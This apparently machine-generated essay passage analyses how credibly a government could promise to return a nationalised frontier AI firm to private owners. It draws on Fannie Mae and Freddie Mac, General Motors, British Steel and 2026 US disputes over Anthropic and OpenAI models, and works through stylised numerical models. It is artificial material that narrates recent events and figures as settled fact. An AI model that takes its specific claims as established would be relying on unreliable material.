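The Treasury secretary was less reassuring that day. In *Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr*, Paulson (2008) called the coming period a "time out" in which policymakers would decide what to do with the companies, but he said they could not continue in their current form. On the next trading day, Fannie Mae's shares fell about 90%, to less than a dollar.

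The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more. In return it got senior preferred shares paying a 10% dividend and warrants for 79.9% of the common stock. Layton (2022), who became Freddie Mac's chief executive in 2012, notes in *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End* that the agreement gave the companies no way to pay the money back. He takes this as a sign that officials never expected the companies to return to their old form.

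By 2012 the companies had repeatedly borrowed from the Treasury to pay the dividend they owed it. In August the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with what became known as the net worth sweep. Each quarter, each company had to hand over everything it owned beyond its debts and a small reserve. In *Changes to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements* (2012), the FHFA said the change was meant to stop the circular borrowing and to "fully capture financial benefits for taxpayers." The National Housing Conference reported at the time that the Treasury also repeated a commitment to wind the companies down and not to let them keep profits, rebuild their capital or return to the market as before.

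The timing made shareholders suspicious. Two weeks before the announcement, the FHFA and the Treasury had received a report that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend they owed. According to *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, a 2026 appeals court ruling published on FindLaw, the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013, when the old dividend would have been $19 billion, and by the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old terms.

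Shareholders sued, and in *Collins* the Supreme Court dismissed their claim that the FHFA had exceeded its powers. The 2008 law let the agency act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency," which the Court took to include the public that the agency serves. The FHFA could therefore reasonably choose the sweep to keep the mortgage market stable, even if it was bad for the companies. The Court also held that the president could fire the agency's director at will, and President Biden replaced the director the same day.

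Shareholders won on a different claim, that the sweep broke the duty of good faith implied in every contract, including the one between a company and its shareholders. A first jury could not agree in 2022. On August 14, 2023, a second jury awarded them $612.4 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). With interest, the judgment came to $812 million, and an appeals court upheld it on July 24, 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026).

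### A broken promise or a known risk

The lawsuits were about profits, and no court has found that the government broke a promise by staying in control for 18 years. It had never set an exit date, and its own director would judge whether its condition for leaving had been met. The 2008 law also openly allowed the conservator to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Investors who lost money because the conservatorship dragged on had mostly taken a risk on how officials would use that power.

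The sweep was different because the jury found that shareholders could not reasonably have expected it. The FHFA argued that they should have expected anything, since the law allowed it to act in the public interest. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a party with broad discretion under a contract must still use it in good faith and that witnesses had described the sweep as unprecedented.

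The judges noted that if the government sold new shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and then swept up the profits again, the buyers could no longer say they had not expected it. They added that paying damages would not stop the agency from imposing another sweep. Investors in a state-controlled AI firm may have the same difficulty, because the government can cite the earlier sweep as a warning. An express ban on such sweeps in the takeover agreement would protect them better than a general duty of good faith.

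*FHFA Appeals Jury Award in Shareholder Lawsuit* (Hollier, 2026) reports that the FHFA also called the award a windfall because many of the shareholders had bought their stock after the sweep, knowing about it. The appeals court let them collect anyway because the claim passed to each new owner with the share. This is useful for an AI firm's owners, who could sell during a long takeover to someone more willing to wait for the lawsuit.

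The way the shareholders measured their loss is less encouraging, because it means the government may owe less for breaking a promise the less investors believe it, which lowers K. They used the drop in the companies' share prices on the day of the announcement, which came to about $1.6 billion, or roughly 1% of the extra money that the Treasury later collected. Shareholders would not have received all of that money, but the drop was also small because the shares were already so cheap. In the example above, breaking a promise that investors think is 75% likely to be kept takes a share from $80 to $20, a loss of $60. If they think it is only 10% likely to be kept, the share starts at $28 and the loss is $8. Damages fixed in advance avoid this problem because they don't depend on the share price.

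The savings bank cases are a closer guide to a promise with a firm date than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are, because the banks had a specific bargain. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are better evidence of what happens when officials promise to leave once conditions are right.

### Eighteen years of control

Several officials have said they wanted to end the conservatorships. In November 2016 Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's choice for Treasury secretary, promised to do it "reasonably fast," according to Howard on Mortgage Finance's *Release 2.0* (2024). Layton explains that the administration then waited two years for the FHFA director's term to run out. In 2019 it let the companies start keeping their earnings, but it had little time left to do more.

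A week before Trump's first term ended, the Treasury declared in its *Treasury Department Blueprint on Next Steps for GSE Reform* (2021) that the conservatorships "were not meant to be indefinite." It left Biden to decide whether to end them, Light reported in *Trump Clears Fannie-Freddie Capital Boost, Leaves Fates to Biden* (2021). Biden's officials did not end them either, and in their last weeks they added a step to the exit. Before the FHFA requests the Treasury's consent, it must now ask the public about ways to end the conservatorships and how ending them would affect the housing market, according to NAHB's *FHFA, Treasury Modify Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Conservatorship Agreements* (2025).

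Trump's second administration talked about selling shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to the public. But in January 2026 the government had the companies buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds, which some critics took as a sign that their release was on hold (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Housing-Finance Reform*). In early June the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, was also named acting director of national intelligence, and analysts expected further delay (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). Two days later Trump said that the companies were together worth $1 trillion, while analysts at the investment bank KBW put the figure at $200 billion to $250 billion. Fannie Mae's shares rose by as much as 10.4% and then lost the gain (The Real Deal, 2026, *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T*). By mid-November the push to privatize had collapsed,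 according to Pascus (2026), *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie*.

The companies' finances are also an obstacle to exit. In early 2026 they had a combined net worth of $179 billion, against a capital requirement of $328 billion, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. If they earned about $25 billion a year and kept all of it, they would need another six years to fill the gap. The Treasury's preferred shares entitle it to the first $400 billion of the companies' value, and this claim grows as the companies keep their profits. On KBW's figures, the claim already exceeds the companies' total value, so the other shareholders would get nothing unless the Treasury gave some of it up.

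The government did much to create this obstacle. It promised to leave when the companies were financially sound, then took their capital for seven years, and in 2020 set a capital requirement that Layton and many others considered extremely high. A government that had promised to return an AI firm once the firm's security was adequate could create a similar obstacle by cutting the firm's security budget or raising the standard.

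### General Motors

The same Treasury handled General Motors very differently. It put about $49.5 billion into the carmaker and received 61% of the new company's shares in the 2009 bankruptcy. President Obama described the government as "reluctant shareholders," and his administration published principles under which it would sell its shares as soon as practicable, set any conditions at the start, stay out of daily business after that, and vote only on the board of directors and a few major decisions.

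The Treasury began selling its General Motors shares in November 2010, when the company returned to the stock market at $33 a share. That sale cut the government's stake to about a third. In December 2012, six weeks after Obama's reelection, the company bought back 200 million shares from the Treasury at $27.50 each, and the Treasury said it would sell the rest within 12 to 15 months. It finished in December 2013, with a loss of about $10 billion.

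This was a real exit, but the old shareholders got nothing from it because the bankruptcy had wiped them out, and the Treasury sold to new investors. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the old shareholders kept their shares but have never regained their votes. General Motors therefore offers limited reassurance to the current owners of an AI firm, because a government can return a firm to private ownership without returning it to its former owners.

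### Why the government left one and stayed in the others

The most obvious difference between the cases is how much money the companies paid the government. By 2019 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had drawn about $191 billion from the Treasury and paid it about $301 billion in dividends. General Motors never paid anything comparable, so the Treasury could get its money back only by selling its shares. Columbia Business School's *17 Years After Financial Crisis, Can Fannie Mae Ever Truly Go Private* reports two speakers' view that the debate over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now centers on how the government could profit from its stake.

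But profit can't be the whole explanation, because the mortgage companies were still losing money when the government decided not to return them to private control. In February 2011, the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Plan Provides Path Forward for Reforming America's Housing Finance Market* set out a plan to wind them down, and Congress was supposed to design a replacement. Layton describes proposals ranging from a government monopoly to a cooperative of lenders, none of which came close to passing. The companies funded about half of American home loans, so officials couldn't close them without a substitute, and after 2012 they had no capital to operate on their own. General Motors needed no substitute, because bankruptcy had cut its debts and investors were willing to buy its shares.

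Officials also kept finding uses for the mortgage companies. The Obama administration asked them to help struggling families stay in their homes, the Biden administration to make housing more affordable, and the Trump administration to buy bonds. By contrast, the rescue of General Motors had mostly achieved its purpose of saving the company and its jobs by the time GM returned to the stock market.

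Political pressure favored giving up the government's stake in General Motors but keeping control of Fannie Mae. Critics called the carmaker "Government Motors," which its managers thought was hurting sales, and its chief executive complained that federal pay limits made it harder to hire. Continued government ownership kept the subject in the news. Few homebuyers know who controls Fannie Mae, but they would notice if releasing it made mortgages more expensive.

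The lack of a replacement seems to best explain why the government stayed at first, and profits and usefulness seem to best explain why it has been comfortable staying since. In terms of the handover condition, B grew after the takeover, and nobody had set a date on which K would apply.

If the state took over one of several frontier AI developers, agencies could buy from that firm's rivals after a handover, and investors would probably be glad to buy its shares, as they were with General Motors. If the state took over all of them, or if the military built its systems around one firm's models, the situation would be more like the one in mortgages. Officials would also find new uses for a frontier model even faster than they did for a mortgage guarantee.

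### Selling slowly and cheaply

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a government sells a state company and wants buyers to believe that it won't interfere afterward. *Credible Privatization* (Perotti, 1995) tries to explain why governments hand over control and then sell the shares very gradually, even though they should sell quickly if private ownership improves incentives. Perotti argues that a government that keeps some shares, without using them to direct the company, will lose money if it later interferes. Its willingness to take that risk helps persuade buyers.

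As a simplified example, suppose shares in an AI firm will be worth $100 each if the government leaves the firm alone and $60 if it interferes, and buyers can't tell which it intends. The government wants cash now, so it values a share it keeps at only 80% of what the share will later be worth, which is $80 if it plans to stay out and $48 if it plans to interfere.

A government that admitted it would interfere could sell every share for $60. It would do better to pretend otherwise and sell them all for $100, so buyers shouldn't pay $100 on its word alone. But suppose they pay that price only if the government keeps 77% of the shares. A government that planned to interfere would then average just under $60 a share,

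0.23 × 100 + 0.77 × 48 = 59.96,

and would gain nothing by pretending. An honest government would average about $85.

The trouble is that 77% of the shares normally means control. If the government can keep only 40%, the price of the other 60% has to fall to $68 before pretending stops paying:

0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 48 = 60.

An honest government would still average $72.80, more than the $60 it would get if buyers distrusted it. Accepting the low price helps prove that the government is honest, because only a government that expects its remaining shares to hold their value would do so.

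For an AI firm, the model predicts that a government that intends to exit will give up its votes early, keep a passive stake for some years and sell the first shares cheaply. Investors should be more suspicious of a government that rushes to sell everything at full price. The General Motors sale roughly followed the first pattern, though the Treasury probably sold in stages to get a better price.

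If the government sold 60% of a frontier developer valued at $1.4 trillion at a 32% discount, it would give up about $269 billion, and Congress might well call the sale a giveaway. Perotti recognizes that when the necessary discount is large, an honest government may prefer to skip it and let investors come to trust it over time. But this could take years, and an AI firm needs money for chips now.

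If the government returns the firm to its former owners, there may be no sale price to cut, but the government could still give up money it is owed. For example, the Treasury could cancel part of its $400 billion claim on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

A passive stake deters a government only from interference that lowers the share price. The government could still direct an AI firm toward surveillance work and pay enough to raise the share price. Investors may also doubt that a stake will stay passive. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) found that at the end of 2000, governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still controlled 62.4% of the firms they had privatized, some through large holdings and others through golden shares.

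### Shares for voters

Perotti's first model is about what the present government intends. Biais and Perotti (2002), in *Machiavellian Privatization*, suggest a way to restrain the next government. A government that favors private ownership sells shares to middle-income voters, who might otherwise support a party that would take the company back or tax it heavily. Once they own shares, such policies would cost them money, so they may vote against that party.

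Voters would have to own enough shares to lose more from a takeover than they gain. Suppose the next government's taking back an AI firm would give each of 100 million voters a one-time gain of $1,000 and cut the value of the shares by 80%. A voter would lose more than $1,000 only if they owned more than $1,250 of shares, so the government would have to place more than $125 billion of stock with these voters. The 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed would be worth about $70 billion, or $700 per voter, which is too little.

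Regular payments, like the $1,000 or so a year expected from Senator Sanders's fund, would be much harder to outweigh with shares. If voters discount the future at 5% a year, permanent payments of that size are worth $20,000, and it would take $25,000 of shares per voter to outweigh them. For 100 million voters, that comes to $2.5 trillion, well above OpenAI's reported valuation.

Middle-income voters may not buy that many shares at the market price, so the government has to sell them for less. The low price attracts more buyers than there are shares, so the government also has to ration them to keep rich investors from taking most of the stock. It may even have to give shares away. *Machiavellian Underpricing*, Biais and Perotti's earlier version of the paper, explains why a giveaway can succeed where a sale fails. If people expect few others to buy, they also expect the opposition to win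 and the shares to fall, so they don't buy either, and their fear comes true. A giveaway avoids this problem because people don't have to be persuaded to accept free shares.

Britain's privatizations of the 1980s are the best-known example of the approach. In 1984 the government sold just over half of British Telecom, so cheaply that the shares nearly doubled in price on the first day. About two million people bought them. The Labour Party had opposed the sale but did not renationalize the company when it returned to power in 1997. It did impose a one-time tax of about £5.2 billion on British Telecom and other privatized companies, basing each company's bill on how cheaply it had been sold. Wide ownership seems to have protected the companies from nationalization better than it protected their profits, and the low sale prices gave Labour an argument for taxing them.

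For an AI firm, the model supports the earlier idea of putting shares due for return into voters' accounts, provided that the government assigns a large block before the next election. Axios reports that Anthropic has argued for universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. The children whose Trump accounts might hold OpenAI's stake can't vote, though their parents can. Households that received their shares only on the handover date would want the government to leave, whereas dividends from a state-owned fund like Sanders's would make them want it to stay.

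Biais and Perotti also say the method may be impossible if insiders must receive large transfers at the start, or if inequality is extreme. Both conditions could apply to AI firms. Founders, employees and investors already own most of a frontier developer, and a promise to give them back all their shares leaves few for anyone else. If AI also took many people's jobs, the typical voter would have more to gain from redistribution and would need a larger shareholding to oppose it.

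### What AI investors said in 2026

AI investors' public comments in 2026 were mostly about whether the government should own shares at all. After news of a possible 5% stake in OpenAI came out in July, investors told Axios it looked like a PR stunt meant to suggest that the public would share in the AI boom. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor with the administration. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, worried that the stake would give one company a government stamp of approval.

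The venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to Sanders's much larger plan. Sacks warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun and could lead to mass surveillance, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Trump sounded more favorable to public ownership the same day, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that this would make people like AI better.

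None of these comments addressed whether a government would give its shares back, since neither plan called for it. Share prices are only slightly more informative. Intel's stock rose sharply after the government bought a stake, although other chipmakers' stocks did well too. OpenAI's reported valuation rose by nearly two-thirds between March and late September, despite the release restrictions and Sanders's bill. Investors may have thought a takeover unlikely, or they may have expected enough growth to make up for the risk.

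## What a renewed crisis does to the promise

A new crisis can defeat a promised handover in three ways. The government may postpone the handover if the crisis comes before the agreed date, take the firm back if it comes afterward, or return the shares on time but keep directing the firm through emergency powers. Expiry dates and escrows mainly guard against postponement and do little to prevent a second takeover once the owners have their shares.

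Britain's steel industry has experienced all three failures since 1951.

### Steel from 1951 to 1988

A Labour government nationalized Britain's main steel companies in February 1951 and lost an election to the Conservatives eight months later. In 1953 the new government passed an act that set up an agency to sell the companies back into private ownership. Labour said it would renationalize them when it next had the chance.

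That threat made the shares hard to sell. The agency offered the companies one at a time, at prices low enough for the dividends to make up for the political risk. It had sold most of the big ones by the end of the 1950s, but it never sold Richard Thomas & Baldwins, one of the largest. Labour returned to power in 1964, and in July 1967 it nationalized the 14 biggest companies, which made about 90% of the country's steel. The government paid shareholders compensation based on past share prices. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the industry again in December 1988, for about £2.5 billion.

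Even in the years between, the private owners did not have full control. The 1953 act also created a board that could set maximum prices and refuse large investments. In 1958 the government wanted new steel jobs in both Scotland and Wales, so it split a planned strip mill in two. It lent £50 million to Colvilles, a Scottish company that the agency had sold three years earlier, to build one of the mills at Ravenscraig, although Colvilles' managers doubted that the mill would make a profit.

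In 1953 and 1967, each government made the changes it had told voters it would make, and neither was responding to an emergency. A crisis became decisive only later, so this period mainly shows how hard it is for a government to bind its successor.

### One Saturday in April 2025

Today's British Steel is a remnant of the company sold in 1988. Its main site, Scunthorpe in northern England, has the country's last two working blast furnaces. The company became insolvent in 2019, and an official receiver kept it running with government support until the Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought it in March 2020, for around £70 million according to the German broadcaster DW. Five years later, the state intervened again. In Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill Debate* (2026), business minister Chris McDonald said the 2020 rescue had changed the owner without improving the business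 or attracting investment.

By March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. Ministers concluded that it was about to stop buying raw materials, which would have shut the furnaces down. They recalled Parliament for Saturday, April 12. According to Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), the official record, members saw the bill 90 minutes before the sitting began at 11 a.m. and had to finish with it by 2 p.m. The House of Lords passed it unchanged, and it became law the same day. Jingye kept its shares, but the business secretary could now do anything the company's managers could.

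Members of several parties asked for a sunset clause. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted one so that ministers would have to return and debate any extension. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, answered that he did not want the powers "a minute longer than is necessary" but could not say how long that would be. In the Lords, two Conservatives proposed letting ministers issue directions for only a year, with the act expiring up to six months after the last direction, as UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* records. That would have ended direct control by October 2026.

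Parallel Parliament's *All 5 contributions to the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26* (2025) records several reasons ministers gave for refusing. They said a fixed date would create uncertainty for workers, and Parliament might have to pass the law again if no solution had emerged by then. Baroness Jones, speaking for the government in the Lords, added that steel was a volatile sector and that ministers might need the powers at other times. Her remarks made the act sound less temporary than the rest of the debate had suggested.

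The industry minister, Sarah Jones, said that a hard deadline would reduce the government's leverage. If Jingye had known that state control would end in a year, it could have refused every offer and waited. A government running an AI firm may face the same problem if it needs the owners to agree to new security measures, because a deadline that reassures them that state control will end also lets them stall. One solution is to settle those measures in the original agreement, so that the government doesn't need the owners' consent later.

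Instead of a sunset clause, ministers promised Parliament that they would report every four sitting weeks, hold a debate within six months and repeal the law as soon as they could. The Liberal Democrat Daisy Cooper asked for repeal within six months at the latest, unless Parliament voted to extend the powers. Reynolds gave an "absolute assurance" that he would seek to do that.

### From control to ownership

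Six months later the government was still running Scunthorpe. It spent £377 million on British Steel between April 12, 2025, and January 31, 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). The spending counted as a loan, but the auditors found no set budget, repayment schedule or end date, the Morning Star reported. They warned that the total could pass £1.5 billion in 2028.

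In April 2025 ministers told Parliament that the emergency law was not about nationalization and that they wanted to invest alongside a private partner. They then failed to agree on a sale with Jingye. A second law, which took effect on July 15, 2026, let them take over steel companies outright. They took over British Steel the next day, and the state has owned it since. According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), a minister apologized to the Commons because the transfer had come into force before Parliament received the regulations. The government had acted outside working hours, citing commercial and diplomatic sensitivities.

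The 2026 act does have a sunset clause. AJ Bell's *Legislation to nationalise steel in UK clears House of Lords* says that the power to take over steel firms ends after two years unless ministers ask for an extension. The Lords limited each extension to two years, with a vote in Parliament each time. An amendment to rule out extensions failed in the Commons by 266 votes to 81, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. McDonald said the government had "no intention" of extending the period but wanted flexibility in volatile times.

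This clause limits new takeovers but does not end existing ones. Ministers could let the power lapse in 2028 and keep British Steel for another 20 years. McDonald told the Commons that nationalized businesses return to the private sector "only once they are successful," which leaves the timing to the government. A sunset clause in an AI bill could easily have the same flaw.

The people making the promises also changed jobs. Reynolds had become chief whip by the time the second bill reached the Commons. By September 2026 he was business secretary again and announced that the government would work toward buying another steelmaker, Speciality Steel UK. Ministers had wanted a private buyer but decided that the lead bidder could not offer enough stability or value for money, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Government moves to acquire Speciality Steel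 UK* (2026). If a government promised to sell an AI firm "to a suitable buyer", officials could likewise keep the firm by deciding that no bidder was suitable.

Breaking faith with Jingye seems to have done the government little harm so far. Jingye said the takeover had damaged Britain's credibility and frightened international investors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation* (2026), but it has an obvious interest in saying so. It also complained, in a statement carried by the news agency AAP, that ministers had refused reasonable compensation because they considered the company worthless. Under the 2026 act, an independent valuer will decide whether Jingye gets anything.

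The comparison with AI has limits. British Steel was losing money and ministers had never promised Jingye a handover date, whereas a frontier developer would probably have eager buyers. But the government kept control of the steelworks despite the losses, to protect a few thousand jobs and a domestic supply of steel, and it would have stronger reasons to keep a leading AI developer.

### Three American disputes in 2026

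The United States has no comparable history with AI firms, but in 2026 it used or threatened emergency powers over AI models several times. None of these episodes involved a transfer of shares.

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military on the condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February, officials gave the company a few days to agree and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. It was doubtful whether a law about priority contracts could force a company to change what its product does, and the government didn't test whether it could. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked those measures in March, but an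 appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

The threat to use the act ended within a week, but the disagreement about who sets the limits continued. The Cairo Review reported that by early June the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology while it was punishing the company.

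The restriction on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, had a clearer legal basis. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

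The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return the next day. If a frontier model leads the market for about six months, the order took away about a tenth of Fable 5's time in the lead.

The government then asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so in the last week of June. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Sam Altman not to release the model without prior approval. Trump's executive order of that month had ruled out a licensing requirement, so the request seems to have rested on no formal power. Because no order required the delay, the request also had no expiry date. By autumn, the delay had ended and OpenAI's public models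 were in the GPT-6 series.

### Restraint or control on call

Someone who trusts the government could fairly point out that it used its powers briefly. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, it returned Fable 5 in under three weeks, and it left Anthropic's other models alone. A government determined to run AI companies would have kept using those powers.

The government lifted the Fable 5 order only after getting something in return, and the law behind the order is still in force, so the Commerce Department could issue another at any time. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that the government expects early access to new models and constant consultation about big launches, whatever the formal rules require. If so, officials may rarely need to use the power again.

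The two readings are compatible, because a government that can easily retake control has less reason to hold on to it. In the running example, B is $30 billion in calm times and K is $50 billion, so the government leaves. This assumes that it can come back. Suppose instead that the handover is irreversible, and that there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis in which control would be worth $160 billion, the average in the example. Leaving then costs the government another $16 billion a year in expected losses, or $32 billion over two years. This raises B to $62 billion, which is more than K, so the government stays.

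Banning a second takeover can therefore keep the government from giving up control in the first place. Allowing one makes it easier for the government to leave, but the owners are less secure afterward. If there is a 10% chance each year that a crisis leads the government to retake the firm, the firm has a 59% chance of staying independent for five years (0.9⁵) and a 35% chance of lasting ten. A reasonable compromise would let the government return in a real emergency but require it to follow a public procedure, pay rent and set a new deadline for leaving. The Fable 5 order met none of these conditions.

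### Why AI emergencies may keep coming

A war or a banking panic usually ends, and the case for emergency control weakens as it does. An AI emergency may not end in the same way. Once a model can find serious software flaws by itself, that ability exists, and other developers will probably match it within months. Each new generation can also raise a new danger. Suppose the leading companies release a dozen major models during two years of state control, and each has a 5% chance of causing an emergency. The chance of at least one is

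1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46%.

A rival state can also create an emergency. Officials could argue that giving up the firm would slow the national effort if a Chinese developer caught up with the American leaders, and that state control was working if the developer fell behind. Similarly, a theft of model weights from a private firm looks like a reason for the state to take over, while a theft from a state-run firm looks like a reason to delay giving it up until the state has fixed the problem.

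Officials would also have a lot of influence over what counts as an emergency. They would see the evidence first and could classify it, and the firm they control might be producing the dangerous new models. Even honest officials would have reason to declare an emergency, because an official who ends control just before a disaster will take the blame, while few people will blame one who keeps control a year longer than necessary.

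Anyone designing a handover should assume that some kind of AI emergency is quite likely to be under way on the chosen date. Crises could become less common, because defenders can use the same models to repair software and governments may get used to AI incidents, as they did to ordinary hacking. The Fable 5 dispute also ended with technical commitments and no lasting takeover.

### An attack three months before the handover

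Suppose the government has run an AI firm for 21 months under a two-year law. Attackers then use AI agents to cut off electricity in several states for a week. Investigators suspect that the agents ran on a stolen copy of the firm's model but can't prove it. The president wants to keep control past the handover date, and most voters agree.

If control ends by automatic expiry, the president needs a new law to extend it. Three months is plenty of time to pass one. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933, although most members had not read it, and authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with one vote against. The extension would probably be short at first, perhaps six months, which would make it easier to support.

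If trustees hold the state's shares, the president first has to ask them for a delay. They might well agree without any pressure, since honest trustees would also worry about returning a firm whose model had just helped black out several states. If they refused and were members of a government commission, the president could fire the objectors and let the rest vote, provided enough members remained. Private trustees with proper contracts would be harder to remove, so the president would need a new law here too.

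A custodian holding shares in escrow has no discretion, so the government could not persuade it to withhold them. The president could try to freeze the shares with an emergency order. The main American statute for this covers property in which foreigners have an interest. Frontier developers have foreign investors, but the other owners would have a good case for getting their own shares released. If the agreement also ended the government's voting rights on the release date, the government would have no votes during a freeze, and only a new law could restore them. However, the government can keep the model weights already on its servers by doing nothing.

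| Device | What the government must do to keep control | How fast it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Pass a new law | One day to a few weeks |
| Trust run by commissioners the president can fire | Win their agreement, or fire those who object | A few days |
| Trust run by protected private trustees | Win their agreement, or pass a new law | Days if they agree, otherwise up to a few weeks |
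| Escrow of shares | Pass a new law, or freeze the shares and fight in court | One day for a freeze, up to a few weeks for a law |
| Escrow of weights that the state has already copied | Nothing | Immediately |
| Any of these, after the shares have gone back | Restrict the firm's models by an export control order | One evening |

These times are rough guesses based on the precedents, but all are shorter than three months. Even an attack in the last week might leave enough time. The devices differ much more in who has to approve them, and how openly, than in speed. An extension by law requires recorded votes, while the order that shut down Fable 5 came from a single department late on a Friday.

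The attack happened while the state was in charge of the firm's security, so it is weak evidence that state control keeps people safe. The owners' lawyers could make this argument in Congress, though legislators might give it little weight a week after a blackout.

A short delay might well be justified, and an escape clause that carries a penalty would allow it. It is harder to keep a justified six-month delay from lasting ten years.

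### Making each extension harder

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" for emergency powers in 2004. Lawmakers would have to renew the powers every two months, and the required vote would rise to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A simple majority could respond to an attack, but a sizable minority could later end the response.

Suppose 95% of lawmakers support continued control of the AI firm just after the blackout, and support falls by 10 percentage points every six months. If they vote on renewal every six months and need a simple majority, control ends after 30 months, when support has dropped to 45%. If the required share of votes starts at 50% and rises by 10 points each time, control ends after 18 months, when 65% support renewal but 80% is required.

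The 65% who have just lost could repeal the 80% rule the same day. In the United States they would have enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Unless the escalator is in a constitution, it works only if some of them are unwilling to be seen changing the rules. South Africa's constitution contains a mild version. Its parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, for up to three months, and after that needs 60%. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government avoided these votes by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time, and it lasted two years.

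Shorter renewals have a better chance of working because they bring the question back after people have calmed down. Using the earlier probabilities for lawmakers who decide separately, an extension passes 86% of the time in a crisis and 34% of the time in calm conditions. Suppose the crisis is over within six months. If Congress grants a single two-year extension, the chance that control lasts the full two years is 86%. If it has to renew every six months, the chance is

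0.857 × 0.343³ = 0.035, or 3.5%.

Short extensions are a weaker limit than they appear, since lawmakers who have voted for one may find it awkward to vote against the next. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. The emergency ended in November 2017, just after parliament had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. A later Congress could likewise make control permanent, or replace a series of short extensions with one long one. Short terms also make it hard for an AI firm to plan a data center, because nobody knows who will control the firm when the center opens.

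Payments to the owners could rise the longer the government keeps control. Suppose the government owes them $10 billion for the first three months after the handover date, and the amount doubles every three months. In calm times, when three months of control might be worth $7 billion or $8 billion to the government, it leaves on time. In a severe crisis, when three months of control are worth $50 billion, it pays $10 billion, then $20 billion, then $40 billion, and leaves rather than pay $80 billion for the next three months. By then it has had nine months to deal with the emergency, and the owners have received $70 billion.

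The contract needs to specify the payment amounts from the first day. Reynolds told Parliament that British Steel's market value was "effectively zero" on the day he took control of it, and Jingye now has to argue about the company's worth with the government that ran it for the next 15 months. The owners of a profitable AI firm would start from a stronger position, but the longer the state ran the firm, the harder it would be to tell what they had lost. Congress could also cancel the payments by law, leaving the owners with only a slow claim for breach of contract, so depositing the money with a custodian would be safer.

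A rule could also require a separate body to declare a new emergency before any extension. The government would have to present evidence of what had changed since the original emergency. In the Fable 5 case, even a modest version of this rule would have produced the written explanation that Anthropic said it never got. In 2026, British ministers cited practical and commercial grounds for rejecting a weaker idea, a duty to consult an advisory committee before taking over a steel company. That objection has some force for a first takeover during an emergency, but much less for an extension, because everyone has known the date for two years.

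The members of such a body would depend on the intelligence agencies for their evidence and would share the officials' fear of being wrong. Judges might resist that pressure better than appointees because the president can't fire them, but courts usually defer to the government on national security. Congress could also bypass the body by enacting the extension itself.

An ordinary law could therefore remove any of the four remedies. The rising payments seem the best to build on because only they would leave the owners with a legal claim after repeal. Six-month renewals could be added to bring the question back to a vote. Neither the payments nor the renewals would stop the government from returning the shares and then controlling the firm by directive. The contract could cover that case by making the payments due for as long as any order singled out the firm's models, but not for general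 safety rules. On the schedule above, an 18-day order like the one against Fable 5 would have cost the government about $2 billion if issued just after the handover date.
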